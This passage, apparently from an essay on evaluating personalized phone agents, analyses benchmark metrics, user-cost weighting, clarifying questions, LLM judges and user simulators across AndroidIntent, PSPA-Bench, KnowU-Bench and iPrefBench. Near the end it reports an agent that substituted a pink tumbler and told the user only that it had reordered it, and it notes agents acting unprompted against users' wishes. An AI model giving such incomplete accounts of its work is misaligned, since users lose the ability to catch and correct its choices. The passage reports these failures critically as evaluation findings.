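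Researchers should also report the worst-served users when an agent will be given to everyone, or when a poor match could do real harm. X matched B at only two steps in ten, which is not visible in either of its averages. However, the lowest score in a group is partly due to chance. If an agent's true match rate were 40% for each of nine users, and each had 70 test requests, the lowest observed rate would be about 31% on average. To reduce this bias, researchers can identify the worst-served users from half of each user's requests and score the agent for them on the other half. With many users, the average for the bottom tenth is steadier than the single lowest score.

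### AndroidIntent's cumulative score

Steps can have different weights too. Lyu and colleagues report a cumulative score for AndroidIntent in which earlier steps count for more:

Cumulative score = sum of (weight × match) / sum of weights

Each step scores 1 if the agent's action matches the user's and 0 if it doesn't. With exponential weights, the first step has a weight of 1, the second *r*, the third *r*² and so on, where *r* is between 0 and 1. Lyu and colleagues don't state how fast their weights shrink. They also call the measure a "cumulative error rate" in places, although a higher score is better.

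The table shows how their six agents scored, in percent, with complete instructions and then with vague ones.

| Agent | Action-type accuracy | Step success rate | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.2 → 49.3 | 26.4 → 20.3 | 52.3 → 22.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 51.0 → 50.5 | 27.4 → 19.4 | 54.5 → 22.6 |
| QwenVL-Max | 51.9 → 51.6 | 29.8 → 24.8 | 53.3 → 27.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 49.4 → 46.8 | 23.5 → 19.9 | 38.6 → 14.9 |
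| GUI-Owl | 54.2 → 53.1 | 24.9 → 17.9 | 50.4 → 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.7 → 46.6 | 26.7 → 20.6 | 52.9 → 26.6 |
| Average relative fall | 4% | 23% | 55% |

Lyu and colleagues report falls of 3%, 20% and 45%. The first two are close to these, but 45% is too low, since the cumulative score fell by at least 48% for every agent. One cause may be UI-TARS-1.5, whose fall they print as 23.7%. Its score fell from 38.6 to 14.9, which is 23.7 percentage points but a relative fall of 61%.

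With complete instructions, the average cumulative score (50.3%) was nearly twice the average step success rate (26.5%), so the agents must have done much better on early steps than on later ones. With vague instructions, the two were close (23.0% and 20.5%), so the agents had lost most of that early advantage.

These averages could arise if the missing details affected only the first step, where success fell by 60 percentage points. Because the requests take about ten steps each, average step success would then fall by 6 points, as it did. If *r* were 0.55, the first step would carry about 45% of the weight, and the cumulative score would fall by 27 points, which also matches. The cumulative score might therefore mostly measure whether the agent opened the right app. Other patterns could produce the same averages. Publishing *r* and the success rate at each position would show which pattern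 is right.

The weighting also affects how large an improvement looks. Lyu and colleagues built a memory system, HIM-Agent, that groups a user's similar past records and gives the agent a typical example. With vague instructions, it raised Qwen3-VL's cumulative score from 26.6% to 42.3%. They report this 15.7-point gain in their abstract as the improvement in execution. Step success rose by only 3.4 points, from 20.6% to 24.0%.

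### Why position is a poor guide to importance

A good reason to give early steps more weight is that an agent that opens the wrong app on a real phone may never reach the noodle shop, which an offline test doesn't show. Lyu and colleagues intend their score to link offline and live results. They didn't test live because many everyday apps won't run on emulators, and a person would have had to inspect every run on a real phone.

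But a mistake's position is a poor guide to how much the user minds it. In Mei's ten-step lunch order, one agent searches instead of scrolling at steps two to four. Another matches her steps except at step nine, where it charges lunch to her work account instead of her wallet. If each step has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, the first agent loses about 44 points and the second about 4.

Early mistakes are often the easiest to undo. Mei can leave the green app by pressing the home button, but the actions that spend money or send a message usually come at the end. An exponential weight also shrinks by the same proportion at every step, although a task's only real choice might come in the middle.

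Another problem with AndroidIntent is that it has only one reference action per step. Even when the request is just "order me lunch", an agent that opens the green app scores zero, the same as one that opens the calculator. Action-type accuracy doesn't distinguish them either, because both chose the right type of action.

The complete instructions help somewhat, because they show how well the same agent does when it knows what Mei wants. But an agent that does worse with a vague request could be choosing a different lunch or failing to order anything. An accepted-action list written for the vague request would separate these cases. If the agent's actions were on the list as often as with the complete instructions, it could still order lunch but was not choosing the one Mei would pick.

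### Asking users how much a mistake matters

Weights based on what users care about are harder to collect than positions but easier to defend. Users can say how strongly they prefer an option, how serious a mistake would be for them, and whether old evidence still applies.

To measure how strongly Mei prefers mild noodles to spicy chicken, a researcher can show her a basket containing the chicken and ask whether she would spend one minute changing it to the noodles, then five minutes, then ten. The point at which she would rather eat the chicken is a rough measure of that preference. She may not spend even ten seconds changing the delivery app. Ning and colleagues use a coarser version of this method in iPrefBench tasks where the usual option is unavailable. The agent should follow the user's preference for alternatives, or stop if no substitute is acceptable.

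Cost depends on what happens after the mistake. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, developed a classification of phone actions in workshops with 12 experts. It has five grades of reversibility:

- The user can undo the action in one step.
- Undoing it takes several steps.
- Undoing it takes several steps within a time limit, as when an app allows two minutes to retract a message.
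- The difficulty changes with the stage, as when someone cancels an order before or after it ships.
- The user needs outside help, such as customer service.

The classification separately covers whether undoing the action restores everything. A retracted message may already have been read, for instance.

Zhang and colleagues also had annotators rate each action's overall impact by how they would feel about an agent doing it. Minimal impact meant the agent could go ahead without asking, moderate meant the annotator would want to confirm the action or see a summary first, and significant meant the annotator would want to step in. These are good questions to ask users, but they concern the action as a whole. Someone may be happy to let an agent order lunch and still be upset if it uses the wrong account, so researchers should ask about the particular mistake.

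They should also ask the user instead of relying on annotators. Zhang and colleagues' first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed on overall impact 95% of the time, but some annotators who agreed on an action's other properties still disagreed about whether its impact was moderate or significant.

For Mei's payment, a researcher could ask what she would do about the wrong account and how long it would take. Suppose she would notice in time to cancel in one case out of three, which would take 3 minutes. Otherwise, she would spend 45 minutes on a refund and an explanation to her employer. The average cost is:

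(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 45) = 31 minutes

She says that each wrong menu route is worth about half a minute of annoyance. The two agents then compare as follows:

| | Searches instead of scrolling | Charges the work account |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that match Mei's | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cumulative score with *r* = 0.8 | 56% | 96% |
| Cost to Mei | 1.5 minutes | 31 minutes |

Only the last row ranks the agents as Mei would. Her estimate of 31 minutes could be far off without changing that order, because the work account is the worse mistake as long as it loses her more time than three wrong routes do.

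The strength of a user's preference overlaps with the harm a mistake causes, so multiplying them would count some of the harm twice. If Mei has already included her dislike of spicy food in her rating of how bad the wrong dish would be, researchers shouldn't add another weight for it. Minutes are a poor measure of some harms, such as sending someone's private photo, so researchers should count mistakes like that separately.

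Users may also apply the scale differently. If Mei's colleague says that he would lose five hours to every mistake, his answers will dominate the total. Researchers can rescale the weights so that each user's weights add up to the same total, but this assumes that every user has the same amount at stake. They should state this judgement, which the per-user average also involves.

### When old choices should count for less

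Weighting records by age is different because it affects what the label should be. If Mei has just chosen dumplings on the test screen, the label is dumplings, whatever she ordered before. Her old noodle orders matter only when researchers have to infer her choice from her history, as in the iPrefBench tasks where recent behaviour departs from an older habit.

One method halves a record's weight after a fixed period, called its half-life. Suppose Mei ordered noodles 24 times about 180 days ago and dumplings six times about 15 days ago.

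| Half-life | Weight of the noodle orders | Weight of the dumpling orders | Inferred choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 × 2^(−180/30) = 0.4 | 6 × 2^(−15/30) = 4.2 | Dumplings |
| 365 days | 24 × 2^(−180/365) = 17.1 | 6 × 2^(−15/365) = 5.8 | Noodles |

The answer changes at a half-life of about 83 days. Researchers can ask Mei whether she has stopped liking noodles or only wants a change. If they can't reach her, they can test which half-life best predicts her later choices, using records that the benchmark doesn't score. The best half-life will probably differ between kinds of choice, because someone may keep the same bank account for decades but tire of a dish in a month.

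### Can an evaluator choose the winner?

If agent X wins when scores are averaged over steps and agent Y wins when they are averaged over users, an evaluator can choose the average that favors the agent they prefer. More elaborate weights offer more ways to do this. This is a serious objection to weighting, but leaving out explicit weights doesn't answer it. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tasks in a benchmark don't inherently need equal treatment, as voters in an election do. If a test contains ten near-copies of a task, an equal average counts that task ten times.

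Weighting all mistakes equally can also hide differences in how serious they are. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) describes a comparison of speech translations in which a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. Most of the human's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were much closer, at 1.9 and 1.4 per 1,000 words.

Another response is to rank the agents on each score and combine the rankings by voting, instead of adding the scores together. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight procedures based on rankings, partly because a plain mean treats all the scores as the same kind of quantity. But voting involves choices too. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes that majority voting between pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose three agents rank X, Y, Z on one score, Y, Z, X on another, and Z, X, Y on a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each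 on two scores out of three. Rankings also discard the size of a difference, so 31 minutes against 1.5 would count the same as 2 against 1.5.

It is better to use explicit weights and limit the evaluator's freedom to adjust them. Researchers should publish the weights and how they obtained them before running any agent. Users should answer questions about how serious each mistake is without knowing which agent makes it. The unweighted scores should appear beside the weighted ones so that readers can see what the weights changed.

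Researchers should then check whether the ranking survives other reasonable weights. In translation research, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, and used resampling to test how stable the ranking of systems was. It chose 5 as the best balance between a stable ranking and one that could tell systems apart. This method is useful for designing a test, but a stable ranking can still reflect the wrong priorities, because resampling translations doesn't measure how much a reader minds a major error.

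*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings, with an average correlation of 0.27, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other three sets gave about 0.05. Even the best set therefore gave quite unstable rankings, and choosing it as the best of the four could easily hide this.

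AndroidIntent's published scores allow a small check of whether changing the weights changes the ranking. With vague instructions, QwenVL-Max came first on both step success and the cumulative score, but GUI-Owl rose from sixth on step success to third on the cumulative score, and UI-TARS-1.5 fell from fourth to sixth. With complete instructions, QwenVL-Max came first on step success and GLM-4.5V came first on the cumulative score. Some of these agents are within a point of each other, so their order may not mean much under either score.

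When comparing two agents, researchers can often just report the weight at which they tie. X and Y tie when user B counts for 25%. Pooling steps gives B 10% and averaging over users gives B 50%, so readers can see why the winner changes and decide which weight suits their purpose. With only a few users, researchers should also resample whole users at each set of weights. If the winner depends on a weight that reasonable people would set differently, researchers should report both results and which users each agent serves better.

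## Judging finished tasks and the questions an agent asks

When Mei says "order me lunch", a good assistant might reply, "The usual noodles?" A test on recorded screens can't reward that question because the recording shows only what Mei tapped. A question asked at the home screen matches neither her action nor anything on the accepted-action list, and nobody answers it. Researchers could add "ask the user" to the list at steps her history doesn't settle, but they still couldn't see what the agent would do with her answer.

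A live test can let the agent ask a question and get an answer. It also doesn't penalize an agent for searching for the noodle shop instead of scrolling. If the agent opens the green app, it has to find lunch there.

However, a live test gives less detail about each step. If the wrong lunch arrives, the result doesn't show which choice was wrong, and Mei's recording may not help once the agent has done something she didn't. Mei usually doesn't take part in the test, since she would have to be available for every run of every agent. Researchers replace her with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and answers the agent's questions. They often add an LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent's behaviour against written criteria.

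### Preferences stated in the request

The simplest live test puts the user's preferences in the instruction. For PSPA-Bench (March 2026), Nie and colleagues invented 100 users and generated 12,855 instructions covering ten everyday scenarios and 22 apps. Each instruction comes from a template with blanks for details such as brand, product category and price range. A program fills the blanks from the user's profile, choosing each time between a lasting preference and a passing interest.

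The weight of a lasting preference grows over a cycle of *C* days. Leaving aside an upper cap, it is:

Weight = *b* + (1 − *b*) × ln(1 + *d*) / ln(1 + *C*)

Here *b* is the starting weight and *d* is the number of days since the cycle began. The weight of a passing interest rises and falls in a sine wave, and the program picks between the two in proportion to their weights. Suppose Mei's taste for noodles has a seven-day cycle and a starting weight of 0.2. Three days after she last ate noodles, the weight is 0.73, and after six days it is 0.95. On the seventh day it drops back to 0.2. Nie and colleagues attribute the reset to satisfying a need, but their formula also resets the weight when a cycle ends, even if Mei hasn't had any noodles.

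Human annotators preferred instructions made this way over those from fixed profiles in 72.5% of comparisons. They judged whether the instructions seemed realistic and suited an invented user, so the result can't show that real preferences follow these curves.

The program fills every gap before the agent sees the instruction, even in the least clear templates, which just list the app, brand, category and price range. PSPA-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can follow a preference it has been told about. This is useful to test because an agent that can't set a price filter can't act on a user's price preference.

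The results on learning from experience fit this reading. Nie and colleagues measured how much agents improved after carrying out some tasks. Mobile-Agent-E keeps a memory between tasks and updates its own rules. On medium-complexity tasks, the share of all steps it completed rose by 6.7 percentage points, but the share of preference-dependent steps rose by only 3.7 points. The experience seems to have helped it more with operating the apps than with following the user's preferences. Agents without a lasting memory changed by less than a point.

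### Preferences hidden in the history

KnowU-Bench (Chen et al., April 2026) requires the agent to find out the user's preferences for itself. It has 192 tasks on an Android emulator with 23 apps. In 42 tasks the instruction is complete, in 86 it is vague, and in 64 there is no instruction and the agent must decide whether to do anything. Each invented user has a written profile and a log of dated actions, such as ordering an iced coffee from a particular app. The agent sees the log but not the profile. GPT-4o plays the user and sees the profile.

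One of the vague tasks is a lunch order. The user, a researcher, is short of time and wants something light at a reasonable price. His log shows that he avoids peanuts, often orders through an app called Tuantuan and pays with Alipay. He tells the agent that it may use another app if that offers a better tradeoff. The simulator's instructions rank avoiding unsuitable food first, cost second, and the usual app and payment method third. An agent can therefore switch apps for a good reason, which a step-by-step comparison would mark as wrong.

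Rules and an LLM judge share the scoring:

Score = λ × rule score + (1 − λ) × judge score

The rules check facts such as whether the order exists, and the judge marks how well the agent met the user's preferences. λ is 1 for tasks that a program can check completely and 0 for tasks that depend entirely on judgement. For mixed tasks, Chen and colleagues write that λ is proportional to the share of requirements that depend on preference, and that more such requirements give the judge more weight. These two statements conflict, because a higher λ gives the judge less weight in the printed formula. Chen and colleagues probably mean that 1 − λ rises with that share.

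A task succeeds only if its score is above 0.99. For example, if λ is 0.5, an order that passes every rule but gets 0.9 from the judge scores 0.95, so the task fails. This strict threshold helps explain why average scores are much higher than success rates. The table shows five of the 11 models tested.

| Model | Clear instruction, easy | Clear instruction, hard | Vague instruction, easy | Vague instruction, hard | Average score on the hard vague tasks |
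|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 70.8% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.80 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100.0% | 62.5% | 32.6% | 27.9% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4% | 66.7% | 34.9% | 20.9% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 83.3% | 20.8% | 25.6% | 2.3% | 0.48 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 100.0% | 29.2% | 16.3% | 11.9% | 0.31 |

On the hard vague tasks, Gemini's average score was close to Claude's, but it succeeded less than half as often. Gemini apparently got many tasks mostly right but missed a detail. Whether that matters depends on the detail, since ordering the wrong drink with lunch is a smaller failure than ordering a lunch with peanuts for someone who is allergic to them. The drop from clear to vague instructions is harder to interpret because the tasks also differ. Giving agents the same tasks with the missing details filled in would show how much of the drop comes from vagueness.

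Chen and colleagues went through all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures. Its success rate implies 48 failures on the vague tasks, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Cause | Failures | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asked too little | 32 (66.7%) | Told to remove clothes the user doesn't like from the cart, the agent kept browsing without asking which ones |
| Met only some preferences | 13 (27.1%) | It removed clothes that were too expensive, but in the wrong shopping app |
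| Couldn't operate the app | 2 (4.2%) | Asked for a case of 24 colas, it tapped the quantity button 24 times and ran out of steps |
| Got the preference wrong | 1 (2.1%) | It made a post public for a user who normally posts only to followers |

Whether asking is the main problem, as these counts suggest, depends on a judgement about how to classify each failure. A failure attributed to asking could instead count as a missed inference if the log contained enough evidence. KnowU-Bench doesn't label which missing details can be inferred from the log, so nobody can check the classification from the score.

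Asking more often didn't guarantee better results. Claude asked 0.4 questions per task on average, while Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse. To measure how well agents use questions, Chen and colleagues divide each task's score by the number of questions, counting zero questions as one. The first question therefore doesn't lower the score, even if it was unnecessary. But an agent that asks two necessary questions and gets everything right scores 1 / 2 = 0.5, less than an agent that asks nothing and scores 0.6. A measure of good questions has to account for what the agent could have known without asking.

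The tasks without an instruction also test the choice of whether to act at all, which step labels rarely cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of these 64 tasks. In 12 of those, it did something the user hadn't wanted, and in four it stayed silent when it should have acted. If Mei's agent orders noodles at noon when she is meeting a friend for lunch, the order may match her habits exactly and still be unwanted.

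### Inferring some details and asking for others

For iPrefBench (October 2026), Ning and colleagues labelled each missing detail as inferable, meaning the user's history has clear evidence for it, or ask-only, meaning it isn't in the history and the agent can learn it only from the user. When Jordan, the benchmark's invented user, asks for a table at the usual restaurant, past bookings identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of people.

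The benchmark has 130 tasks in 26 mock apps on an iOS simulator. At the start of each task, the agent receives a history of Jordan, the simulated user. The history lists 3,051 past events as dated sentences, including orders, payments, messages and workouts. The agent can tap, type, swipe or send Jordan a question. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Jordan, using a hidden profile with 92 entries and the task details that the agent can learn only by asking. Its instructions are to answer only what the agent asks.

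Coding agents drafted 188 candidate tasks. Eight people revised them, two others carried them out in the simulator, and 130 remained. Of these, 76 have at least one ask-only detail. Where possible, the reviewers chose answers that differ from the app's preset values, so that an agent can't easily succeed by leaving the presets unchanged.

Each task has separate criteria for operating the phone and for choosing for the user. On average, there are about two action criteria, such as making a reservation, and about three personalization criteria, such as booking the right restaurant for the right number of people. An LLM judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, marks each criterion as passed or failed using the screenshots, the actions and the hidden answers. The agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every criterion.

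Two further measures cover the agent's questions:

Recall = different ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

Precision = different ask-only details the agent asked about / all requests for information

Suppose Mei wants a table at her usual restaurant, and the time and party size are ask-only. The agent asks which restaurant she means, then asks twice how many people are coming. It asked about one of the two ask-only details, so its recall is 50%. Only one of its three requests counts as correct, because the restaurant was in her history and another request was a repeat, so its precision is 33%. Ning and colleagues add up the counts over all tasks before dividing.

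| Agent | Action criteria | Personalization criteria | Tasks fully right | Question recall | Question precision | Inferable details | Ask-only details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 76.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 64.8% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 60.9% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% | 69.2% | 40.1% |
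| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 63.9% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 58.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 55.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 54.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 62.1% | 29.4% |

Every agent did better on details it could infer than on those it could learn only by asking, and even the best agent asked about fewer than half of the latter. When agents did ask, their questions were almost always clear and easy to answer.

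The agents also got some ask-only details right without asking. All seven recall figures fit a total of 113 such details, so Kimi K3 asked for 18 of them. The "ask-only details" column gives equal weight to each of the 76 tasks that have any, so those 18 could have contributed at most 18 / 76 = 24%. Kimi K3 scored 39.3%, so the rest must have come from guesses or preset values that happened to be right. A check of the finished task counts these lucky matches as correct, just as an intention alignment rate counts a lucky tap, which is a good reason to report recall as well.

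To see what went wrong, Ning and colleagues examined every failed task from Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They found a personalization error in 89% and 84% of the failures. They sorted the errors by where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent noticed that there was anything to decide:

| | The agent didn't notice the decision | The agent noticed but chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
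| Ask-only | It booked a round trip for the dates the app had filled in | It assumed that a ride "with friends" was for four at most, when there were five people |
| Inferable | It booked a Japanese restaurant without choosing bar seating, as Jordan does at such places | It recorded a run as the usual morning workout, although Jordan had switched to cycling |

The problems shown in the two columns need different remedies. An agent that never notices the travel dates won't ask about them, even if it is willing to ask questions. Qwen, by contrast, often considered asking but then found reasons to guess instead.

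### When to ask

Ning and colleagues tried adding a pre-task phase in which the agent reads the request and the history, lists what it can't settle, and asks about it. The counts in the last three rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Claude Sonnet 5: usual | Claude Sonnet 5: clarify first | Qwen3.8-27B: usual | Qwen3.8-27B: clarify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
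| Ask-only details right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Question recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Question precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Tasks fully right | 51 | 70 | 34 | 46 |
| Ask-only details asked about | 29 | 96 | 24 | 78 |
| Unnecessary requests | 19 | 130 | 10 | 50 |

Claude got 19 more tasks fully right and made 111 more unnecessary requests, or about six for each extra success, compared with about three for Qwen. I think most people would accept six unnecessary requests to avoid a flight on the wrong dates, but not to avoid a notebook in the wrong colour. The clarification phase hardly changed how well Claude operated the apps or inferred details from the history, which is why it still failed almost half of the tasks.

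Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be right without it. If an answer would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when:

(1 − chance of being right) × cost of a mistake > cost of the question

Suppose answering a question takes Mei 15 seconds, and getting the wrong lunch is as bad for her as losing ten minutes. The agent should ask which dish she wants unless it is at least 97.5% sure. If using the wrong delivery app is only as bad as losing 30 seconds, the agent should ask about the app only when it is less than 50% sure. If Mei has noodles on 70% of days and chicken on the rest, noodles are the best guess from her history, but the agent should still ask because 70% is below the 97.5% threshold.

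iPrefBench largely avoids such cases, because the reviewers revised Jordan's history until each inferable detail had a clear answer. A question about one of those details is therefore usually redundant. With a real person's messier history, the same precision formula could penalize an agent for sensible caution. Researchers would need to label details by how strongly the history supports an answer, or ask users which questions they were glad to get.

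When given more history, Qwen3.8-27B inferred more details correctly and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also missed more of the necessary ones. Between no history and the full record, its recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it asked about 24 instead of 38 of the 113 details it could learn only by asking. A long record of restaurant bookings can make a guess about tomorrow's party size seem reasonable, even though it contains no information about tomorrow.

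### When the habit no longer applies

An agent that has learned a user's habits must also follow instructions that depart from them. In 11 iPrefBench tasks, the instruction contradicts Jordan's usual choice, for example by requesting a premium ride when Jordan normally takes the cheap one. The agents' personalization scores were lower on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, even though these preferences should be the easiest to get right because the request states them. Their action scores didn't fall by a comparable amount.

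One possible explanation is that stored preferences influence a model even when they are irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys a lively home full of people and wants to buy something for a moody cat. The memory of social gatherings makes the model more likely to mention them in its answer. If irrelevant preferences have this effect, a relevant but outdated one could easily compete with the user's current request.

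Changed preferences are harder because nobody tells the agent about them. In the workout example, the agent relied on Jordan's older pattern of morning runs and missed the switch to morning rides over the past month. To create tasks like this, Ning and colleagues add new events to the history, change what the apps display and update the hidden profile so that the simulator and judge use the new preference.

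This gives the task a definite answer, but a real change of behaviour might not have one. For example, a runner who has cycled for a month may have a sore knee and intend to run again next week. Asking "Ride or run?" would be sensible, but the benchmark treats the answer as inferable, so the question would lower the agent's precision. Before scoring a real user's changed habit this way, researchers should ask whether the change is lasting.

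In the 13 tasks where the usual option is unavailable, the agent should tell the user before it picks a substitute or stops. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks as usual, and every agent got more of the ask-only details right. The agents seem to respond better to an obstacle on the screen than to missing information.

The agents still failed in several ways. One agent looking for a ribeye steak ran ten different searches and revisited the old order until it reached the 50-step limit, although Jordan would have accepted a strip steak. Another agent preparing a weekly grocery order couldn't find the usual orange chicken and left it out without considering a substitute.

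The worst case, in my view, was an agent that couldn't get Jordan's insulated tumbler in cream, bought a pink one, and reported only that it had reordered the tumbler. The colour might have been a forgivable guess, but Jordan would learn about it only when the parcel arrived, perhaps too late to cancel. A live test should check what the agent tells the user as well as what it buys.

### What agreement with human labels establishes

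All three benchmarks rely on language models for part of the scoring, so their authors compared the models with people.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PSPA-Bench | Which steps the agent completed in 100 runs | The model agreed with the majority of three annotators 93% of the time |
| KnowU-Bench | Overall scores for 26 runs | Rules and judge together came closer to the average of four experts than rules alone |
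| iPrefBench | Criteria, task success and questions in 100 runs | The judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of task results |

Some of this agreement would happen by chance, since most criteria have the same result. Cohen's kappa corrects for that, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 for PSPA-Bench. For iPrefBench, it was 0.89 for the criteria and 0.94 for the task results. These high values show that a model can apply a written criterion to a run much as a person does.

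Two annotators checked iPrefBench's judge, but each labelled a separate set of 50 runs. We therefore don't know how often two people would have agreed, or whether the judge's few disagreements with the annotators were its mistakes or theirs. Nie and colleagues measured annotator agreement for PSPA-Bench and found that their three annotators agreed closely. They also found that 42% of the model's errors involved partly completed steps and 31% involved valid routes missing from the checklist.

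Claude Sonnet 5 was both iPrefBench's judge and one of the agents being judged, so it could have favoured its own runs. Ning and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.7 Flash mark all the runs again, and the two judges agreed on 95.9% of criteria. This makes favouritism less likely, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people and models which facts about a user should affect a chatbot's reply. The models largely agreed with one another but picked 20% to 40% more facts than people did. The models also rated personalized replies well above generic ones, while people found them no better in 54.6% of cases.

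Those people were judging for someone else, and judging a chatbot reply depends much more on taste than judging a restaurant booking. Judges should be more reliable when a criterion has a definite answer, such as a party of three. KnowU-Bench includes harder criteria. In one task, a 19-year-old student wants to text his mother for money, and the judge marks whether the message has enough slang and playful emoji. KnowU-Bench compares the judge's marks with experts' marks on 26 runs across many kinds of task, which is too few to check judgements like this.

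Replacing the judge with fixed rules wouldn't solve the problem either, because rules can give consistent results that still differ from the user's own judgment. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that checks the final state of a database. Participants rated 70.6% of the runs that failed this check as successful, and 33% of the runs that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these differences may come from participants overlooking a company policy or from known errors in τ-bench.

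### A profile is not a person

Ning and colleagues checked 89 of the simulator's replies, all from the usual setting, and found that 86 were supported by Jordan's profile or the task's hidden details and answered exactly what the agent had asked. In two of the other three, the agent had asked something unnecessary in a task with no ask-only details, so the simulator had to improvise. The simulator probably improvised much more often when Claude Sonnet 5 clarified first, since the agent made 130 unnecessary requests there. Those replies would have been worth checking too.

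More importantly, this check compares the simulator with a document, not with a person. If Mei's profile includes "prefers mild food", a faithful simulator will choose the mild dish whenever an agent asks. Mei herself might say that she doesn't mind today, that it depends on the price, or that she hasn't decided. Jordan always has an answer to an ask-only question because a reviewer wrote one. The student in KnowU-Bench always wants slang and emoji, but a real student might write differently to his mother than to his friends.

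Survey evidence suggests that longer profiles only partly solve this. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that simulations of survey participants were easier to predict from a few profile details than the participants themselves were. The simulations' accuracy was 0.765 with demographic details alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compares the modest correlation between such simulations and the people they imitate to the correlation between height and intelligence. Interviews may work better. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), simulations based on Park and colleagues' interviews matched people's answers to a social survey 0.83 times as well as people matched their own earlier answers, compared with 0.74 for simulations given only demographic details.

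Simulators also converse differently from people. Zhou and colleagues compared their participants with 31 simulators and found the simulators too polite, cooperative and ready to supply information. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o, which plays the user in KnowU-Bench, wrote short messages in 1% of its turns, while people did so in 29%. iPrefBench's instruction to volunteer nothing should make its simulator less ready to supply information, but it can't make the simulator impatient.

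The participants in that study were following assigned goals, so they had little reason to change their minds. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real decisions from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a matchmaking service. The simulator read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. It imitated eventual buyers quite well. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely changed the difference in how well it imitated the two groups.

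A phone agent's user can lose patience with questions. Mei might stop answering after the third one and order lunch herself, but Jordan will patiently keep answering. The clarify-first results therefore probably overstate how much a real user would gain from so many questions.

The direct test is to have real users write or approve their own profiles, then ask each user and their simulator the same questions. Researchers could compare how often the simulator matches the user with how often the user gives the same answer when asked twice. They should also include questions that the profile doesn't settle and allow "I don't mind" as an answer, because a person and a profile are most likely to differ there.

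### Choosing between step labels and live tests

Step labels are better for measuring whether an agent picks the means or route a particular person would. The labels can come from the person's real actions, every agent sees the same screens, and a new version of an agent can go through thousands of steps without anyone answering its questions. Step labels also show exactly where an agent tapped the credit card when Mei would have tapped the wallet.

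A live test is necessary to support claims about the result, the agent's questions or how it handles the unexpected. It is also fairer to an agent that reaches the right result in its own way. For example, if Mei cares only about getting mild noodles before her meeting, scoring each of the agent's taps is of little use.

To claim that an agent chooses as its user would and can be trusted to finish the job, researchers need both. They could do it as follows:

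1. Score many agents on the choice steps in real users' recordings, using both labels.
2. Run the same kinds of request live in working copies of the apps, with a simulator answering questions, and report the result, the recall and the precision separately.
3. Repeat a smaller set of the live tasks with the real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend covering each area and both easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

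Differences between the test results can show what to fix. If an agent matches Mei at most choice steps but brings her the wrong lunch in the live test, the recorded screens may have guided it by revealing her earlier choices. If it matches few of her steps but she is happy with the lunch, the step labels probably record habits she doesn't care about. If the simulator rates the result as satisfactory but Mei doesn't, the researchers should correct the profile or the simulator before they change the agent.
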